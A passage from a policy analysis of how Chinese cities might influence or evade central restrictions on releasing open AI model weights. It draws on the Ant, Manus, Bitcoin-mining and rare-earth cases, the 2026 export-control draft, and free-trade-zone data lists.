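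The city's stake probably did little to ease the pressure on Ant. Hangzhou invested in one subsidiary two years after the halted listing, when national leaders wanted the economy to recover from the pandemic. In December 2022, shortly before the Chongqing approval, they had promised to support platform companies. The stake may have reassured regulators that the lending unit had a responsible shareholder, but they still fined Ant, and the listing planned for 2020 never took place.

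### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched the agent in March 2025. Local governments appear to have promoted it only modestly at the time. That month Beijing city announced that the company's earlier product, an assistant called Monica, had completed the registration required of chatbots, and state television ran a story about Manus. Registration is a routine step, though foreign reporters took both events as a sign of official support. No city fund is known to have owned shares in the company.

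In the summer of 2025 Manus laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it at the end of December for about $2 billion. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal with other departments, as Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports. From March the authorities barred two Manus founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

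On 27 April 2026, the NDRC issued a one-sentence order that prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, which the NDRC hosts. By then, Meta had owned Manus for four months and had already integrated its operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

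Meta and Manus carried out much of the order in about four months. By mid-June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had created since the purchase, and gave them until the 23rd to save copies. By early September the founders were back in charge. But ownership was still unsettled, and Tencent was under discussion as the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

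The order did far more to reverse the sale than to recover the technology. The parties can return shares and delete accounts, but they can't erase what Meta's engineers learned about the product while they had access to it, and outsiders can't check whether anyone kept copies of the code.

The Manus case is weak evidence about local resistance because the cities had already lost the company when it moved to Singapore. If the order brought its staff and taxes back to China, the city of Beijing or Wuhan could even gain. But the case does show how the central government could put pressure on a lab without a city's help. A founder in China who cannot leave has a strong reason to cooperate, even if his company is headquartered abroad. Meta also had reasons to cooperate, since advertisers based in China provided more than a tenth of its revenue in 2024.

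### The closest case to a withholding order

Of the four cases, the halted Ant listing is the closest to an order to withhold model weights. The central government had to stop one well-known company from doing something public on a known date, and it acted two days beforehand. Hangzhou had much to lose but no part in the decision. MOFCOM could similarly summon a lab's managers before a planned upload.

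Ant's listing differs from a release of model weights in the last step. Ant could not list without the exchange, so one suspension was enough to stop it, but a lab can upload its weights without going through any such gatekeeper. A lab can also finish a model in secret and publish it without warning, which Ant could not have done with its listing.

An order issued after the weights were uploaded would be more like the one against Manus, but the NDRC would have no single buyer like Meta to pressure.

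The Bitcoin and rare earth cases are less useful for predicting how a famous lab would behave. They would become more relevant if the centre also tried to stop people inside China from keeping or sharing weights that a lab had already published, because it would then have to police a great many people, most of whom could easily hide the files.

Companies also moved in three of the four cases. Cryptocurrency miners went to the United States and Kazakhstan, rare-earth mining spread to Myanmar, and Manus went to Singapore. A lab that expected a withholding order might also try to leave, and its city would lose the whole company. That threat would give local leaders a better argument against an order than the loss of a few open releases. But the treatment of the Manus founders makes leaving look riskier than it did in 2025.

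These cases cannot be used to estimate how often localities comply with central orders. They are well known because the centre cared about them or because evasion became a scandal, and orders that localities quietly ignored rarely attract as much attention. The cases also cannot show which condition mattered most. In the Ant and Manus cases, the actors were few and easy to see, and central bodies enforced the orders. Any of these conditions could explain the quick results. The rare-earth campaign also began under earlier leaders, when the centre had a weaker hold on local officials.

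| | Bitcoin mining | Rare earths | Ant and Alibaba | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to obey | Many miners, concentrated in a few provinces | Many mines, smelters and traders | Two companies | One startup and Meta |
| How visible evasion was | High for large mines, low for small ones | Low | Very high | High for ownership, low for copied know-how |
| What localities lost | Income from surplus power | Growth and mining income | A record listing and much of Ant's value | Little, as the company had already left |
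| Who enforced | Provinces and state power companies, under central pressure | Mostly local governments, later police and national groups | Central regulators | The NDRC, with other central bodies |
| After about a year | 21% of world mining in January 2022, down from 46% | Illegal mining and smuggling continued | Listing still halted; Alibaba fined | Too early; mostly unwound after four months |
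| After several years | About 12% in mid-2026 | Two groups hold all the quotas; some smuggling persists | Ant fined in 2023, then pressure eased | Not yet known |

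## Local influence on drafting, exemptions and the moment of release

A city can obey every central order and still affect whether its labs publish their models. It could persuade the ministries to write a milder rule or to exempt companies registered in the city. It could also be slow to pass on an instruction on the day a lab plans to upload a model. The central government has little reason to punish a city for asking for such changes, and would find it hard to prove that a delay was deliberate.

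### Who softened the October draft

In July 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) was considering a much stricter rule than the one it proposed in October. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, the ministry consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on whether to stop foreign users from downloading the weights of the most advanced Chinese models. Foreigners could still have used the models online. People in the industry reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make Chinese companies less competitive abroad.

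Some of the July ideas reappeared in the October draft in a milder form:

| Idea under discussion in July | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Stop foreigners from downloading the weights of top models | Automatic licence for open releases |
| Bar foreign factories such as TSMC's from making advanced chips that Chinese companies designed | Automatic licence for having chips made abroad |
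| Tighten control of foreign takeovers of strategic startups | Companies must register before listed technology comes under foreign control |

The ministries relented where a strict rule would have hurt the big companies most. They were firmer on takeovers, which matter mainly to founders and investors who want to sell. This is what one would expect if the big companies' objections influenced the ministries. Xi's speech of 17 July probably didn't settle the matter at once, because regulators were still gathering the companies' views when the Financial Times article appeared on 21 July, the date given in a Hoover Institution press list (2026).

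Graylin and colleagues report that foreign demand for running Chinese models had become the labs' main source of growth, because few customers in China pay for text models. The July proposal would not have restricted online access, so most of that income was safe. But the labs stood to lose the free downloads that lead many foreign developers to try a Chinese model at all.

The cities' influence is much harder to find. MOFCOM's spokesperson said in October that the ministries had heard from research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies, but didn't mention local governments. There is no public evidence that Hangzhou, Beijing city, Shanghai or any other local government lobbied on the 2026 controls.

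Local governments had the opportunity to influence the draft. Under the Ministry of Commerce's notice, anyone could comment by email, fax or letter, and could propose changes to the technical thresholds and the simplified procedures. Organisations only had to stamp their comments with their official seal. A municipal commerce bureau could have commented this way, but it would more likely have called the ministry or written an internal report, and outsiders would see neither. The Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai could also have used their Politburo seats to influence the draft. The lack of evidence that the cities intervened is therefore only a weak sign that they didn't.

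A company can also use its city to reach the central government. Graylin and colleagues note that people often describe access to city and provincial leaders as the most valuable thing local governments offer AI companies. A small startup in Hangzhou might need the mayor's help to get a hearing at a ministry. Alibaba and Zhipu were already in the ministry's meetings and could make their own case, so it would be a mistake to credit Hangzhou or Beijing city with a concession just because it suited them.

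Local governments will have more chances to lobby, because the spokesperson promised that the ministries would keep adjusting the catalogue and remove technologies that were no longer advanced. A city whose best lab has a model just above a threshold could argue at each revision that the threshold is out of date. The city would risk little by asking, because the ministries have already said they will consider such requests.

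### The free-trade zones' data lists

Cities have already gained a say over data exports. Under Chinese law, companies that send "important data" or large amounts of personal information abroad generally have to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), sign a standard contract or obtain a certificate, as Huld explains in *The “Negative Lists” Easing Data Export in China’s FTZs*. Multinational companies found this cumbersome. On 22 March 2024 the CAC relaxed the rules and authorised free-trade zones, where the central government lets local governments try out looser economic rules, to write their own "negative lists" of data that still requires the CAC's procedures. Companies in a zone can send all other data abroad freely. Ten provincial-level zones have issued lists, according to Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones*.

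Beijing city published a list in August 2024 that set out 198 data fields in 23 business situations, covering cars, medicines, retail, civil aviation and AI training data, according to the law firm Han Kun (2024). City officials wrote it after surveying companies about their needs, according to the city commerce bureau's official explanation (北京市商务局, *政策解读*). The city thus used its new power early for an industry it was already promoting. Shanghai followed in February 2025 with a list for its free-trade zone and the Lin-gang development area.

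Shanghai extended its list to the whole city in April 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai expands application of negative list for outbound data transfers* (2026). Beijing did the same in May and added four fields, including medical devices and self-driving cars, according to the Beijing government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026). Zhejiang's measures assign provincial offices to draft lists for a zone that includes part of Hangzhou.

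The centre kept a veto over the zones' lists. The CAC's rules require approval only from the province's Party cyberspace commission, after which the zone files its list with the CAC and the national data agency. In practice, a central body that coordinates data security also approved the first lists from Beijing and Shanghai. Shanghai's cyberspace office also credits the CAC with guiding the work in *答记者问*, its official answers about the city's list. According to Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*, the CAC now helps each zone fit its list to local industry, and the lists cover 17 fields, including reinsurance and seeds.

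Local governments also include officials whose job is security rather than growth. Beijing city's 2026 measures direct officials to make data exports as convenient as possible for companies, but they put the city's police and state security bureaus in charge of the scheme alongside its commerce bureau. Zhejiang's measures do the same at the provincial level.

The central government may also take the power back. According to Huld, recent central measures propose a single national list. If that list replaces the local ones, the zones will have served as a trial for a national policy, and cities will have less room to differ.

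### A similar exemption for models

No ministry has proposed letting zones decide which models labs may publish, and there would be little point while open releases get automatic licences. It would become useful to a city if MOFCOM withdrew those licences. An exemption on the model of the data lists could then work like this:

1. MOFCOM and the science ministry authorise free-trade zones to list the models that need a full licence before release.
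2. Zhejiang's officials survey the local labs and draft a list that covers, say, only models with more than 5 trillion parameters.
3. A central body approves the list.
4. A lab registered in the zone files a notice for its 2.5-trillion-parameter model and uploads it the same day. A lab elsewhere with a model of the same size waits weeks for a licence.

District officials could also have a role in reviewing model releases. When a Beijing company applies to export data, its district checks the application first, within ten working days, and sends its opinion to the city for a joint review, according to 北京市政府's *申报指南（2026版）*. If the city used this procedure for models, Haidian district, which owns shares in Zhipu, might give the first opinion on whether Zhipu could release one.

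The centre would have good reason to refuse, however. If a zone's data list turns out to be too loose, the CAC can tighten it and stop further transfers, but it cannot recall a model once its weights are out. A data list also mostly affects the data of companies in that zone, whereas anyone in the world can download a model that one zone has let through. The loosest zone would in effect set the rule for the whole country. Suppose Beijing city required a licence above 2 trillion parameters, Shanghai above 3 trillion and Zhejiang above 5 trillion. Foreign users could then get models of up to 5 trillion parameters from labs in Zhejiang without any licence having been required.

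Shanghai might do better with an exemption MOFCOM has already promised. Its spokesperson said technology exports for cooperation among members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization would receive extra help. The city could offer to host projects that share models with member countries. But those projects would send models to chosen recipients, and the promise would not obviously cover a public release.

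### Could a lab move to a friendlier city?

A lab can move its registered seat without the consent of the city it leaves. Under national rules in force since March 2022, it applies to the registrar in its new home, and the old registrar may not withhold its files without good reason. The lab must also amend its articles of association, which requires two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Winning that vote would be easy for DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng controls, and harder for Zhipu, whose founders have only about 30 per cent.

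Moving within China would currently gain a lab nothing, because the registration duty and the proposed automatic licence are the same everywhere in the country. A move could help if provincial offices reviewed open releases under the 2009 Measures and one of them was known to be lenient, or if zones had their own lists. Even then, a new address alone might not be enough. Shanghai's 2026 data measures apply to companies that are registered in Shanghai and send their data abroad from there. A similar rule for models would exclude a lab that registered an office in Shanghai but did all its work in Hangzhou.

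A famous lab that moved shortly before a release would also attract MOFCOM's attention, and the central government can put pressure on people wherever their company is registered. Staff working on advanced AI at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters couldn't immediately verify (Ghosh 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). An engineer who moved from Hangzhou to Shanghai would presumably still need approval.

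The new city might want something in return, such as shares in the company. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments both seek shares in startups, and that companies with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers. The State Council's ban on funds meant to attract companies from elsewhere would also make it harder for a city to pay for a move openly.

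No lab is known to have moved between Chinese cities to get easier rules on publishing weights, but the threat of a move may matter more than actual moves. If Zhejiang's officials feared losing DeepSeek to Shanghai, they might hurry its applications even if DeepSeek never asked. But cities also copy one another's concessions, and when ten provinces offer similar terms, few companies gain much by leaving home. Companies once had to register inside a free-trade zone, often far from the city centre, to use Shanghai's data list. After the city extended the list, the first company to file under the new rules was the Asia-Pacific arm of Zara's parent company, in the central district of Jing'an, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai streamlines outbound data transfer filing for multinationals* (2026).

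### Release day

Uploading a model takes very little time. In seconds,

upload time = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

An official who learned of a release on the morning it was due would probably be too late to stop it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at about 550 gigabytes, would take 73 minutes to upload over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A model of 2.5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about five and a half hours, or 33 minutes over a connection ten times as fast. A lab can also upload the file to a private page days earlier and make it public by changing one setting.

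A city government could prevent a forbidden release only if it knew the schedule, and a lab that planned to disobey would be very unlikely to share it. An official who knew the schedule could call the founder or, in an extreme case, send police to the office. The city has no technical control over the lab's servers.

A city could more plausibly help to cause a release that the centre did not want. Suppose MOFCOM sends an instruction to Zhejiang's commerce department late on a Friday. The lab, which has heard nothing, publishes on Saturday as planned, and the department forwards the instruction to Hangzhou on Monday. Nobody has defied an order, and an investigator would struggle to tell whether the delay was deliberate. MOFCOM can avoid this by calling the lab directly, as it did for the summer meetings, because the city can cause this kind of lapse only if the order is sent through it.

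A mayor could also encourage a lab to release its weights by promising to protect it, but the promise would mean little because the central government has power over both the mayor and the founder. So in most cases the lab decides whether to release, and sometimes a single employee does. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its first Llama model to selected researchers, someone posted the weights online for anyone to copy, which no local government could have prevented.

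The earlier example of five labs, each with an invented 5 per cent chance of a forbidden release in a given year, gives a rough idea of how much a city's encouragement would add. Suppose one city's support doubled the chance for one lab:

| Situation | Chance of at least one forbidden release |
|---|---|
| All five labs at 5% | 23% |
| One lab at 10% because its city encourages it, four at 5% | 27% |
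| All five labs at 1% after direct central warnings | 5% |

With these numbers, the centre would gain far more by frightening all the labs than it would lose through one disloyal city. A city's encouragement would matter more if the labs were otherwise very obedient. If four labs stayed at 1 per cent and the encouraged fifth returned to 10 per cent, the total would rise from 5 to about 14 per cent.

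### Can the centre stop a release?

Webster says the Chinese government "certainly has the ability" to stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. But that general ability does not guarantee success on a particular day, because officials have to know about a model, decide that it is too dangerous and reach the lab before it uploads. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 a day ahead of its announced date, so an official who had planned to call on the last day would have been too late. Webster's claim is more convincing when the centre decides early about a known company's planned release than when it faces a leak or gives a last-minute order.

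Other analysts expect the central government to restrict only the most dangerous models. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that as the cyber and biological risks of open-weight models approach those of systems such as Anthropic's Mythos, China may find the models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) argues that the Chinese government has watched Washington work with American labs to control access to such models and wants a similar power. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) interprets the October draft as an attempt to control how the technology spreads abroad without stopping most of it.

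This is a plausible forecast, but the draft supports only part of it. The ministries have singled out the strongest models for control, but a lab can avoid that control almost automatically by publishing openly. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) relays a comment from one of the state broadcaster's social media accounts that MOFCOM had spent longer explaining what it would leave alone than what it would control. Witzke may still be right about later models. If the ministries create a stricter tier, the obvious thing for companies and cities to bargain over will be where it begins.

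The lab leaders whom Graylin met in July reported no government pressure to close their weights. Graylin offers three possible explanations: the labs had not yet heard about the policy, officials disagreed about it, or officials were considering something narrower than a general move to closed models. The first can't explain every lab's answer, because Reuters and the Financial Times both named Zhipu and Alibaba among the companies that MOFCOM consulted. The leaders may have meant only that nobody had ordered them to close a model, which would be true even if officials had asked for their views on limiting downloads. They also had a commercial reason to reassure a foreign visitor. The October draft fits the third explanation, but it came three months later, so it may instead reflect how officials settled a disagreement.
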